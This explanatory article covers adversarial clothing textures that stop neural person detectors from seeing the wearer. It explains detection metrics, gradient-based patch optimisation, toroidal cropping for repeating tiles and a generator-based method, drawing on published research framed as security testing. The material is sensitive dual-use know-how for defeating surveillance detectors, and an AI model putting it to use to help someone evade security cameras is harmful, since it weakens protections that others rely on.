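# Repeating adversarial textures for clothing

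## Person detectors and the printed patches that fool them

Adversarial clothing carries a printed pattern that makes a person detector miss the wearer, who is still plainly visible to people. The detector is a neural network that draws a box around each person in an image and gives each box a confidence score. A computer finds the pattern by changing the print's colours in small steps until the detector misses the wearer. Many automated surveillance systems use such a detector as their first step, and a detection can start a recording or raise an alarm.

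The first patterns of this kind were single pictures, about the size of a person's chest, on cardboard or on the front of a T-shirt. Later work covers the whole garment with a small repeating pattern, so the effect depends less on which side of the wearer faces the camera. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, printed such a pattern on polyester and had a tailor sew the cloth into T-shirts, skirts and dresses.

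Computer-vision researchers in universities and companies do most of this work, and they usually present it as security testing. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) warned that an intruder could pass a camera unnoticed by holding up a small cardboard plate. Hu and colleagues want researchers to re-examine how reliable widely used detectors are. Privacy is another obvious motive, since a shirt that hides an intruder would also hide a passer-by who dislikes automated monitoring, but both groups justify their work on security grounds.

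Evading the detector also doesn't guarantee evading the whole surveillance system. A tracker, which follows each person from frame to frame, may recover someone the detector briefly lost, and night cameras often add a thermal sensor. For these reasons, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that single-frame tests cannot establish how robust a whole system is.

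### From an image to a few boxes

YOLOv2, a 2017 detector targeted in much of the early work, shrinks the image to a grid with one thirty-second of the original resolution, so a 416 by 416 pixel image becomes a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell proposes five boxes, which makes 845 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a width, a height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains an object) and one score for each class of object, such as person or dog. YOLOv2 is a one-stage detector because it produces all of this in a single pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain something and then classifies the contents of each region.

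Most candidate boxes are useless, and several of the rest outline the same person. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes the usual clean-up. The software first deletes every box whose score is below a chosen confidence threshold. It then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every remaining box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box until every box has been kept or deleted.

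Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of equal height are each 90 pixels wide and one is 30 pixels to the right of the other, they share a strip 60 pixels wide and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.5. IoU is also used to score detectors. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual convention, which counts a box as correct when its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. A box can therefore be shifted sideways by almost a third of a person's width and still count as correct.

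A detector is harder to fool than a network that only labels whole images because it produces so many candidate boxes. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of candidates may overlap one person, and if a pattern lowers only the best one's score, NMS keeps another. The pattern has to push all of their scores below the threshold at once. Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10 and YOLO26, learn to output one box per object without NMS (Chakrabarty, 2026, *YOLO26*). The early clothing attacks all targeted detectors that use NMS.

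### Scoring an attack

Average precision (AP) is the standard metric for a detector. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the people present that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lets in more false boxes. AP accounts for every threshold by measuring the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold falls.

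Suppose an image collection shows four people, and the detector returns four boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The box at 0.7 outlines a coat stand and the other three are correct, so the detector misses one person. Each correct box adds 0.25 to recall, and precision is 1 at the first correct box, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. AP is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. An attacker tries to lower AP. If the attack removes the boxes at 0.9 and 0.8, the coat stand has the highest score, precision at the one person still found is 1/2, and AP falls to 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13.

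An AP under attack means little without the AP on unaltered images beside it. Hu and colleagues used the detector's own boxes on the original photographs as the correct answers, so their clean AP is 1.000 by construction. Wu and colleagues reported a clean AP of 63.6 out of 100 for YOLOv2. A control is also necessary, because anything that covers part of a person hurts detection somewhat. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a plain grey rectangle lowered YOLOv2's AP to 48.0, and the pattern they had optimised against that detector lowered it to 10.7.

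Attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images in which the detector misses the person, is easier to interpret. Hu and colleagues count a miss when no box above the confidence threshold overlaps the true box with an IoU greater than 0.5. The measure's weakness is that a strict confidence threshold discards more low-confidence boxes, which makes the attack look more effective.

To soften this, Hu and colleagues average ASR over nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and call the result mASR. For example, if the best box around a wearer scores 0.35 in one photograph and 0.85 in another, the detector finds the wearer in both at thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3, so ASR is 0. From 0.4 to 0.8 it misses one of the two, so ASR is 0.5 at those five thresholds. At 0.9 it misses both, and ASR is 1. The mean is (5 × 0.5 + 1) / 9, or about 0.39. As with ASR, a higher mASR is better for the attacker.

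### How a computer optimises a patch

An adversarial patch is a printed image of fixed size that makes a detector miss the person carrying it. Producing one works like ordinary neural-network training, except that the program adjusts the pixels of the patch instead of the network's weights.

Thys and colleagues started with a patch of random pixels. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians to locate the people, then pasted the patch onto each person at a fixed position relative to the bounding box. They ran the detector on the altered photographs and recorded the highest objectness score. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each input affects a network's output, showed how to change each pixel of the patch to lower that score. They changed the pixels slightly in that direction, a method called gradient descent, and repeated the process with the updated patch.

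Thys and colleagues found that a patch's effectiveness depended heavily on which score it was trained to lower. At a detection threshold of 0.4, 87% of the original detections remained with a patch of random noise, 78% with a patch that lowered only the class score for "person", 39% with one that lowered the product of class score and objectness, and 26% with one that lowered objectness alone. Attacks on the class score tended to make the detector assign the person to another class, and one patch from these trials came to resemble a teddy bear, which is a class in the detector's training data. Wu and colleagues penalise every candidate box whose score is above or just below the cut-off and ignore those far below it, so that none of the patch's capacity is used on boxes that are already well suppressed. Hu and colleagues lower the average confidence over all boxes.

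Left to itself, this procedure can produce fine coloured speckle, so researchers add a smoothness penalty, the total variation (TV) loss. Hu and colleagues write it as

TV = Σ ( |p(i,j) − p(i+1,j)| + |p(i,j) − p(i,j+1)| )

where p(i,j) is the pixel in row i and column j. The sum adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A uniform area contributes nothing, and a fine black-and-white checkerboard contributes as much as possible. Wu and colleagues give a further reason for the penalty: their program shrinks the patch before pasting it, so it would hardly ever use some pixels, and smoothing ties those pixels to their neighbours. Thys and colleagues add a penalty for colours that an ordinary printer cannot reproduce, and the program minimises the weighted sum of all these terms.

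A patch that works in one exact position on a screen may well fail in front of a camera. The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. In place of the detector's score on one fixed view, the program minimises the average score over a whole range of random changes t:

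minimise over P the mean of L(t(P))

where P is the patch and L is the score to be lowered. In practice the program draws fresh random changes at every step. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise. Athalye and colleagues used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They also found that it has a price: the wider the range of changes, the more the object's appearance generally has to change. The pixels of a patch can already take any value, so there the price presumably appears as a weaker effect in each single view.

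Rotation and scaling keep a patch flat, but cloth wrinkles. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, modelled the wrinkles with a thin plate spline, a formula that takes control points with known displacements and calculates a smooth displacement for every pixel in between. It combines a flat transformation (shift, stretch, shear) with one bending term per control point, proportional to r² log r, where r is the distance to that point. To get realistic displacements, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people moving in it, and matched the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then warped the adversarial pattern in the same ways while optimising it. Hu and colleagues apply random thin plate splines instead.

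All of this requires access to the detector's internals, which supply the gradient. Testing the pattern on that same detector is a white-box attack, and testing it on a different detector is a transfer attack. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, call transfer "grey-box", while Wu and colleagues class it as "black-box". Someone facing a real camera rarely knows which detector it uses, so white-box figures are close to a best case for the attacker. Thys and colleagues acknowledged that their patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

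### Cardboard, then a T-shirt

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) calls the work of Thys and colleagues the first physical attack on person detection. Their patch was a printed square about 40 centimetres across, held in front of the body. The percentages above come from patches pasted digitally into test photographs. They tested the printed version only on film and gave no success rate, but judged that it worked quite well if the person held it in the right place. Most failures in the digital tests also occurred where the patch was off-centre. They suggested a T-shirt as the next step.

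Xu and colleagues made an adversarial shirt, using a spline to model wrinkles in the cloth. For comparison, they also printed a patch of the cardboard type on a shirt, after optimising it again on their own footage. In videos of people walking, that patch hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 18% of frames, while their own shirt did so in 57%. Inserting their pattern digitally raised this to 74%. Without the spline, the figures were 37% for the printed shirt and 48% for the digital version, so modelling wrinkles accounts for a large part of the gain. These percentages cannot be compared with an mASR, because the researchers used a single, fairly strict threshold of 0.7 and counted a frame as a success only if the detector also found a person in ordinary clothes.

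The shirt worked well only up to about 20 degrees from face-on and about 4 metres from the camera. At 30 degrees the success rate fell sharply because part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer resolve the print. Posture also mattered because it could hide part of the print. The shirt succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place but only 32% when the wearer sat. Covering part of the print with a hand could make it fail completely.

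Optimising the same picture more carefully would not obviously fix this, because a patch has one size and one place on the body, and a camera to the side captures only a slice of it or nothing. Hu and colleagues call this the segment-missing problem. They replaced the patch with an adversarial texture, an optimised pattern that covers the whole surface of the garment and can be printed on any length of cloth. The pattern no longer has to face the camera, but it has to work in whatever piece the camera captures.

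## Why every cut of the fabric must work, and cropping on a torus

Printed fabric comes as a roll, and a tailor cuts sleeves and panels from it wherever they fit. When someone wears the garment, the camera's position, the wearer's posture and the folds in the cloth determine which part of the print, or crop of the texture, appears in the picture. The pattern's designer has little control over where the crop falls.

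According to Hu and colleagues, covering the garment with copies of one patch does not remove the segment-missing problem, because the camera then captures parts of several copies and perhaps no complete one. They therefore require the texture to have crop robustness, meaning that crops taken at any position keep the adversarial effect.

### Repeating a finished patch

The easiest way to cover a garment would be to repeat a patch that already works. Hu and colleagues tried this with the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues and the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues, copying both from the original papers. They digitally pasted the patterns onto the people in the 288 test photographs of Inria Person, a standard pedestrian-detection dataset, and ran YOLOv2 on the edited images.

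Pasting the whole cardboard patch lowered AP from 1.000 to 0.352. When Hu and colleagues repeated the patch edge to edge and pasted random crops of the result instead, AP was 0.827. A repeating texture of random colours gave 0.963, so the patch had lost most of its effect. AP for the T-shirt pattern rose from 0.744 when pasted whole to 0.844 when repeated and cropped. This pattern had less effect to lose, because Xu and colleagues had optimised it on their own private footage and it was already weak on the Inria photographs. The figure of 0.352 seems reliable, since a fresh patch that Hu and colleagues made with the code released by Thys and colleagues gave an AP of 0.378.

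These pairs of figures compare a crop in the ideal position with a crop in a random one, so they don't prove that repetition itself does harm. To separate the effect of position from that of repetition, Hu and colleagues moved the crop progressively further from the original patch. They call the size of this shift the shifting ratio. At 0 the crop coincides with the patch, and at 1 the patch lies completely outside the crop. The single patch lost its effect as the ratio grew. Repeating the patch reduced this loss, but much of it remained. The texture from their full two-stage method stayed effective at every shift.

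The repeated patch still has trouble because a crop can contain parts of several copies and no whole one. Suppose the tile, the unit that repeats, is 300 pixels wide and high, and the crop is the same size. If the crop starts 100 pixels to the right of a tile's corner and 60 pixels below it, it contains parts of four copies. The largest part measures 200 by 240 pixels and covers 53% of the crop. The others cover 27%, 13% and 7%.

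When a crop is placed at random, the border between two copies splits its width into two parts, and the wider part takes up three quarters of the width on average. The same is true of the height, so the largest piece of any one copy covers 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of the crop on average. In the worst position, the borders cross in the middle of the crop, and each of four copies covers 25%. Only about one crop in fifty contains 90% or more of a single copy. These percentages are calculated, not taken from the experiments of Hu and colleagues.

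The name "segment-missing" is slightly misleading, because a crop as large as the tile contains every pixel of the patch exactly once, but in four blocks that have swapped places. The patch's optimisation always placed the same part of the picture on the same part of the body, and the finished pattern could depend on that. Nothing in training matched the patch's left edge to its right edge either, so repeating it adds hard lines that were absent during training. The AP figures can't separate these two causes, but a method that trains on randomly placed crops deals with both.

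### The average crop and the worst crop

A repeating texture is easy to write down. Let P be the tile, with a side of n pixels, and let P(i, j) be the pixel in row i and column j, counting from 0. The texture T is then

T(i, j) = P(i mod n, j mod n)

where "i mod n" is the remainder after dividing i by n. With n = 300, column 310 of the cloth has the same colours as column 10, because 310 mod 300 is 10. The side length n is the period of the texture.

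Shifting a crop by a full period along either axis gives an identical crop, so there are only n × n different crops of a given size, however long the cloth is. For a tile 300 pixels on a side, that is 90,000 crops. A pattern that works in all of them works at every position on any flat piece of the cloth. This does not account for folds, distance or the shape of the body.

"Works in all of them" can mean two things, though. Write L(a, b) for the detector's remaining confidence in the wearer when the crop starts at (a, b), averaged over many photographs. Then

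average effect = the sum of L(a, b) over all positions, divided by n²

worst crop = the largest L(a, b) over all positions

A tile's worst value can be much higher than its average. Suppose one tile gives a detection confidence of 0.1 at nine positions out of ten and 0.9 at the tenth, for an average of 0.18, while another gives 0.25 everywhere. Minimising the average favours the first tile. But with a confidence threshold of 0.5, a detector would find the wearer of the first tile at a tenth of all positions and the wearer of the second at none.

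Whether the worst crop or the average matters more depends on the system behind the camera. If a single detection raises an alarm, one crop that fails to hide the person is enough, and someone who walks past for ten seconds shows the camera many different crops. If the software acts only after detecting a person in several frames in a row, the average is a better guide.

The clothing attacks mostly minimise an average over random changes, as Expectation over Transformation does by design, and a random crop position is one more change to average over. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020), a study of adversarial patches, noted that nobody had yet investigated the trade-off between attack success and the range of transformations a patch has to survive.

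Experiments on image classifiers suggest how far average and worst-case success can differ. In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) altered small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection so that four classifiers would mislabel them. Each alteration was meant to work on six versions of the picture: the original, two mirror images, a change of brightness, a change of contrast curve and a crop. Alterations optimised for the average over these versions fooled the classifiers on 85% to 91% of individual versions, but succeeded on all six for only 56% to 72% of pictures.

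They then minimised something closer to the worst case. They gave each version a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternated between improving the picture and moving weight towards the version with the highest remaining loss. A penalty pulled the weights back towards equality, because putting all the weight on the hardest version would make the target jump about from step to step. This raised the all-six success rate to between 60% and 77%, and the average success rate rose slightly too. So the worst case can improve without lowering the average, at least with six versions. Tracking the loss and weight of 90,000 positions would take much more computation.

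The worst case can be approximated with less computation. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that image classifiers are far more accurate on pictures with a random shift and rotation than on pictures with the worst one. Finding the exact worst one is impractical, so the study draws ten at random and trains on the worst of them. The same method would easily carry over to crop positions.

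Hu and colleagues train and test on random crops, so their AP figures describe the typical crop, and they give no figure for the worst one. Their shifting experiment is somewhat reassuring, since a very bad position in the texture would probably have caused a bump in the curve. But each point on the curve pools a whole set of photographs, so it could hide failures in individual ones.

### Cropping on a torus

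If each training step cuts a random crop from inside the tile, pastes it onto people and improves it, training misses most of what a camera could capture from the cloth. With a 300-pixel tile and 150-pixel crops, a crop that has to fit inside the tile can start at only 151 positions in each direction, while a crop of the cloth can start at any of 300. Only 151² of the 300² possible crops, about 25%, lie inside one tile. The rest cross a border between tiles, and training would never sample them.

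Toroidal cropping removes the texture's border. It is named after the torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Joining the left and right edges of a square rubber sheet makes a tube, and joining the tube's two ends makes a torus. This surface has no edges, so a square crop fits anywhere on it. In practice, the remainder operation gives the same result by wrapping coordinates that pass one edge of the texture round to the opposite edge.

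Hu and colleagues tested this directly on pixels, in a variant they call the Toroidal Cropping Attack. It starts with a tile of 300 by 300 pixels. At each step the program draws a random row a and a random column b, and fills a crop C of 150 by 150 pixels using the rule

C(i, j) = P((a + i) mod 300, (b + j) mod 300)

If b is 250, the first 50 columns of the crop are columns 250 to 299 of the tile. Since 300 mod 300 is 0, the crop then continues with columns 0 to 99. A crop that runs off the bottom wraps around to the top in the same way. The program then treats the crop like any ordinary patch.

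Backpropagation calculates how each pixel of the crop should change. Each crop pixel is a copy of one tile pixel, so its correction is applied to that tile pixel. A crop of this size covers a quarter of the tile, so the other three quarters get no correction from it. The next step draws a new crop position. After training, the tile is repeated across the fabric.

The wrap-around matters most for pixels at the edge. With ordinary cropping, the tile's corner pixel appears in only one of the 22,801 possible crops, while a pixel near the centre appears in almost all of them, so the corner would hardly train. On the torus, each pixel appears in 22,500 of the 90,000 possible crops, so every pixel has the same one-in-four chance of being updated at each step.

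Cropping on a torus also explains why no seam appears between tiles. Ordinary crops never place the tile's last column beside its first, so training would not discourage a sudden jump in colour between them. On the torus, nearly half of all crops contain that join. The smoothness penalty then applies there as it does anywhere else, and the detector's score falls only if the pattern also works across the join.

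If the tile is shifted 40 columns to the right, and the columns that drop off come back in on the left, the crop positions are only renumbered and the average over all of them stays exactly the same. Nothing in the optimisation therefore distinguishes the tile's border from any other line. The pattern can still contain strong edges, but they are no more likely to lie on the border than elsewhere.

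The tile made this way gave an AP of 0.664 on random crops, clearly better than the 0.827 of the repeated cardboard patch. YOLOv2 was the target in both cases. Toroidal cropping solves the problem of position, but a pixel tile that has to work everywhere ended up much weaker than the whole cardboard patch, which has to work in only one place and reached 0.352. The full method of Hu and colleagues applies the same wrap-around to the input of a pattern-generating network and reaches 0.362.

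*Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) got the same effect for thermal cameras without taking remainders. Its tile is a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each either insulating or not. The method repeats the tile five times in each direction, then cuts out random pieces between 10 and 30 squares wide. Pieces wider than the tile always contain a join and show some squares twice. Pasted onto people in thermal photographs, the optimised pattern lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 87.7%. A random grid lowered it by 57.9% and a blank patch by 30.1%, so the optimisation accounts for only about a third of the fall. Thermal detectors seem easy to disturb with any strong checkered pattern.

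Another way to avoid seams is to penalise them openly. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, build a camouflage print from a set of different tiles and let the program choose which tile goes where. Each tile has a label on each of its four edges, much like a domino. One penalty falls when neighbouring tiles have matching labels. A second is the average colour difference between adjacent pixels on either side of a join:

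seam loss = the mean of |T(p) − T(q)| over all pairs of adjacent pixels p and q that lie on opposite sides of a join

The second penalty is necessary because matching labels do not guarantee matching colours. A single tile repeated on a torus needs none of this, because its only neighbour is itself and every step samples the joins. A crop across a join can have smooth colours and still fail to fool the detector, so *AdvTiles* also uses the detector's score on rendered images of a whole clothed figure.

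Wang, Long and colleagues also argue that prints optimised as a whole depend on the global pattern staying intact, which makes them sensitive to folds, partial covering and changes of scale. This is close to the segment-missing problem. The criticism is fair for a picture fitted to one layout, but applies much less to a texture trained on small random pieces from the start.

### Cropping from a larger picture

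A texture can be crop-robust without repeating. Hu and colleagues also tried a Random Cropping Attack, which optimises one large picture using ordinary crops of 150 by 150 pixels that do not wrap round. They used pictures of 300 by 300 and 900 by 900 pixels. Neither can cover cloth of arbitrary length, because the picture has an edge and any pattern beyond it was not trained.

The table gives the AP that Hu and colleagues measured for YOLOv2 on the Inria test photographs. A lower AP means a stronger attack.

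| Texture | Position of the crop | AP | Covers any length of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours, repeated | random | 0.963 | yes |
| Cardboard patch, whole | exact | 0.352 | no |
| Cardboard patch, repeated | random | 0.827 | yes |
| T-shirt pattern, whole | exact | 0.744 | no |
| T-shirt pattern, repeated | random | 0.844 | yes |
| Toroidal cropping, 300-pixel tile | random | 0.664 | yes |
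| Random cropping, 300-pixel picture | random | 0.606 | no |
| Random cropping, 900-pixel picture | random | 0.855 | no |

The 300-pixel picture did somewhat better than the toroidal tile, by 0.058, although both have the same number of pixels, because its task was easier. Any 150-pixel crop from a 300-pixel picture includes the middle or comes within a pixel of it, so the program can concentrate on the centre and nearly every crop will contain some of it. The test uses the same kind of crop, so the picture has this advantage there too. A repeating tile has no region that appears in nearly every crop. If someone printed the 300-pixel picture side by side on fabric, three quarters of the crops would cross an untrained join, and the picture's advantage would very probably disappear.

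The result for the 900-pixel picture is stranger. At 0.855, it is worse than the repeated cardboard patch, which nobody had trained for random crops. Hu and colleagues attribute this to "difficulties in optimizing a large patch" and don't explain further.

Nine copies of the 300-pixel toroidal tile, laid in a three-by-three block, make a 900-pixel picture, and every crop of that picture is a toroidal crop of the tile. A random crop of the block lands on some positions of the tile up to 2.25 times as often as on others, so the block's score need not match the tile's exactly. But the tile's training covered all positions equally, so the block should still score somewhere near 0.664. A much better 900-pixel picture than the one that scored 0.855 therefore almost certainly exists, and the optimisation failed to find it. The poor score doesn't show that large patterns without repetition are weak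 in principle.

The likely reason is that each pixel received too little training. The large picture has 2.43 million colour values to set, against 270,000 for the small one. Each crop covers a thirty-sixth of the large picture but a quarter of the small one. If both runs had the same number of steps and crops per step, an average pixel in the large picture received a ninth as many corrections. Crops from distant corners also have no pixels in common, so training on one corner does not improve another. In effect, the program had to make dozens of patches and join them up, with the amount of training normally used for a few. Longer training might close much of the gap, but Hu and colleagues do not report such a test.

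The thermal experiments of Zhu and colleagues show a mild version of the same effect. When they varied the tile from 10 to 50 squares a side, the fall in AP was 64.9% at 10, peaked at 87.7% at 20 and slipped to 83.4% at 50. Too few squares give the program too little to adjust, but beyond a certain number, adding more brought no benefit. This suggests that repetition not only covers the cloth but also helps the optimisation, because it keeps the number of things to optimise small and lets each crop improve every copy of the tile at once.

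Random cropping without wrap-around can be useful when the position of the print is roughly known. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, fit a non-repeating texture to a 3D model of a shirt and trousers, so each part of the print has a set place on the garment. They make the texture 10% wider and higher than the garment needs, crop a full-sized piece from a random position at every step, and then print the central piece. They call this position jittering.

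Without jittering in training, the texture lost some of its effect as soon as they shifted it, and more jittering made it withstand shifts better. Small shifts are unavoidable on real people, whose bodies differ from the 3D model. But an allowance of 10% is enough only if the tailor places the print correctly to begin with. That isn't guaranteed when cloth is sold by the metre, so the pattern has to tolerate a shift of any size.

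## Generating the repeating unit

When toroidal cropping is applied directly to pixels, the program has to set 270,000 colour values, and the resulting tile is only moderately strong. The program can instead adjust far fewer numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into a pattern. Hu and colleagues use a neural network as that procedure in their full method, TC-EGA (Toroidal-Cropping-based Expandable Generative Attack). A simpler version of the idea appeared two years earlier in work on cars.

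### Enlarge and repeat

Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, looked for paint patterns that make a detector miss a car. They worked entirely in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that wraps a 2048 by 2048 pixel texture around the vehicle. They assumed no access to the detector's internals, and the simulator's renderer supplies no gradients, so they could only try patterns and observe the detector's score. Trial and error is unlikely to find good values for all 12.6 million colour values in the texture.

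Their Enlarge-and-Repeat process therefore starts with a small square of 2^p by 2^p pixels. It enlarges each pixel to a uniform block of 2^e by 2^e pixels, then repeats the enlarged square 2^r times in each direction. The result has to fill the car's texture, so

2^p × 2^e × 2^r = 2048

In all four settings tested, the small square had 16 by 16 pixels, so there were only 768 colour values to find. With e = 5 and r = 2, each pixel becomes a block 32 pixels wide, the tile is 512 pixels wide, and the texture holds 16 copies. The large blocks are meant to stay visible under varied conditions. The tile is repeated because a camera at any one angle sees only part of the car, which is the same as the segment-missing problem.

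To find the colours, they rendered 100 random patterns and kept the best 20. They then made small random changes to the best five and rendered the car again from 16 camera positions. When a change lowered the detector's score, they tried further changes in the same direction. The table shows the share of test images, taken from 96 camera positions, in which the detector still found the car. For a plain black car the share was 0.91.

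| Width of a colour block | Copies on the texture | Random colours | Colours after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 64 pixels | 4 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 32 pixels | 16 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 16 pixels | 64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Sixteen copies of a random pattern lowered the detector's performance more than one copy of a carefully searched pattern. The blocks shrink as the number of copies grows, so the table cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of block size. Sharp edges also seem to matter. When a small random pattern was stretched over the car by interpolation, which blurs neighbouring colours into each other, the detector still found the car in 88% of images.

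Designing an adversarial texture is also easier for a car than for a shirt. The simulator always puts the same part of the texture on the same door, so the pattern doesn't have to work under arbitrary shifts.

### Strong patches and varied patches

TC-EGA has two stages. In the first, Hu and colleagues train a generator network to turn random numbers, called the latent variable z, into adversarial patches. In the second, they keep the generator fixed and search for the z that gives the best repeating texture.

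The first stage needs a definition of a good patch. Hu and colleagues give each patch τ an energy:

U(τ) = (U_obj(τ) + α U_TV(τ)) / β

U_obj is the average confidence of the detector's boxes after the program has distorted the patch at random and pasted it onto people in photographs. U_TV is the smoothness penalty, and α and β are constants. A smooth patch that suppresses the detector has low energy. They then define a probability distribution in which low-energy patches are more likely:

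p(τ) = exp(−U(τ)) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering β increases the preference for the stronger of two equally smooth patches. If the patches leave average confidences of 0.2 and 0.5, the stronger one is exp(0.3), or about 1.35, times as likely as the weaker one when β = 1, and exp(3), or about 20, times as likely when β = 0.1.

Calculating Z would mean adding up over every possible picture, so nobody can sample from p directly. Hu and colleagues instead train the generator so that the distribution of its outputs, q, comes close to p. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For this p it works out as

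KL(q‖p) = mean energy of the generated patches − H(q) + log Z

H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how varied the generated patches are. Z does not depend on the generator, so it can be ignored. Closing the gap therefore requires patches that are strong on average and different from one another.

Without the entropy term, the best generator would produce the same patch for every input, the strongest it could find. This failure is common in generative networks, and here it would leave the second stage with only one patch to choose from.

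Entropy is difficult to measure for images, so Hu and colleagues replace it with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The entropy of the patches equals the mutual information I(τ, z) between patch and latent variable, plus whatever uncertainty about the patch remains once z is known. The generator adds no randomness of its own, so z fixes the patch completely and they treat the remainder as a constant. The objective becomes

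minimise: mean energy − I(τ, z)

To estimate I, they train a small auxiliary network T alongside the generator. It takes a patch and a latent variable and returns a number, ideally high if the patch came from that latent variable and low if it came from another. The estimate is

mean of −log(1 + exp(−T)) over matching pairs, minus the mean of log(1 + exp(T)) over mismatched pairs

If patches contain no information about their latent variables, the best T can do is always return 0, and the estimate is −2 log 2, or about −1.39. If T can always distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones, the estimate approaches 0. Training also adjusts the generator's weights to raise this estimate, which favors visibly different patches for different inputs.

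Hu and colleagues go too far in stating as a theorem that this objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence. Their estimator, taken from the earlier method Deep InfoMax, rises with the dependence between patch and latent variable but is a different quantity from mutual information. They also note that the "constant" remainder is infinite for continuous variables, so dropping it is only a formal step. It seems safer to read the objective as a sensible way to encourage both strength and variety, with β setting the balance. They did not test a generator trained without the information term, so that term's contribution to the final texture is unknown.

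### Why any part of a larger output should work

The generator has to produce a pattern for cloth of any length, although training can only use small patches. Hu and colleagues therefore build it entirely from convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over its input, and each output value is a weighted sum of the input values under the kernel. The same weights work on a wider input, which gives a wider output.

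Their generator has seven layers. During training, it takes a grid of 9 by 9 cells with 128 numbers in each cell and outputs a colour image of 324 by 324 pixels. After training, it can take a grid of any larger size. They call it an expandable generator and argue that every part of its output is equally adversarial.

1. Every number in the latent grid is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. Two windows of the same shape, anywhere in the grid, therefore have the same distribution.
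2. Each patch of the texture depends only on a limited window of the latent grid.
3. Every layer applies the same weights and the same activation function at every position, so the calculation that leads from window to patch is the same everywhere.
4. The same calculation, applied to inputs with the same distribution, gives outputs with the same distribution.
5. Patches of equal size therefore have the same distribution wherever they lie in the texture.
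6. The first stage has trained the generator so that patches of this size roughly follow p. Every patch of a larger texture then does so too.

Hu and colleagues prove step 4 as a theorem and derive step 5 by working through the network one layer at a time. The reasoning was already known from texture synthesis, where a program learns from a sample of a material to generate more of it. Jetchev, Bergmann and Vollgraf (2016), in *Texture Synthesis with Spatial Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave a short version of the argument for a convolutional generator that takes independent noise as input. They called the output stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same everywhere.

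Steps 1 and 4 are sound. Step 3 needs more care, first at the edges of the grid. Suppose a layer averages each cell with its two neighbours, and the cells are independent with variance 1. In the interior, the output has variance 1/3. At the edge, one neighbour is missing and is commonly replaced with a zero. The output there is the average of two random numbers and a zero, so its variance is 2/9 and its distribution no longer matches the interior's.

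Hu and colleagues write that all their layers have "zero padding" and that the layers need it "to avoid the boundary problem". The term usually means a border of zeros around a layer's input, but such a border would create the problem. The phrase makes sense if it means padding of size zero, so that a layer computes an output only where the kernel fits entirely inside its input.

Their proof also suggests that the layer adds no padding. In it, a patch w cells wide needs an input window of w + a − 1 cells, where a is the width of the kernel. With a kernel 3 cells wide, 10 output cells need 12 input cells. This holds right up to the edge only if there is no padding. The proof sets boundary conditions aside, so it doesn't settle the question, but no other reading fits the argument.

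If the layers added zeros, every training patch would include edge effects that are absent from the middle of a long piece of cloth, and step 6 would fail. Jetchev and colleagues did add zeros around the borders, and they cut away the affected strips when they wanted a seamless tile.

Step 3 has a second weakness, which the proof leaves out. Its formulas describe plain convolutions, which cannot turn a grid of 9 cells into an image 324 pixels wide. The generator must contain layers that enlarge their input, and such layers compute neighbouring output pixels differently. For example, a simple enlarging layer might turn each input cell x into two pixels, x and x/2. A row of independent cells with variance 1 then gives pixels with variances 1, 1/4, 1, 1/4 and so on. Shifting this row of pixels by two leaves its statistics unchanged, but shifting it by one does not.

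So the argument establishes only that two patches have the same distribution if they lie a whole number of latent cells apart, which is slightly weaker than step 5. The ratio of 324 to 9 suggests that a cell corresponds to about 36 pixels, though kernels that reach beyond a cell could account for part of the output. The statistics may vary within that distance. The variation is probably small, since the generator learns to suppress the detector over the entire patch, but this would need to be tested.

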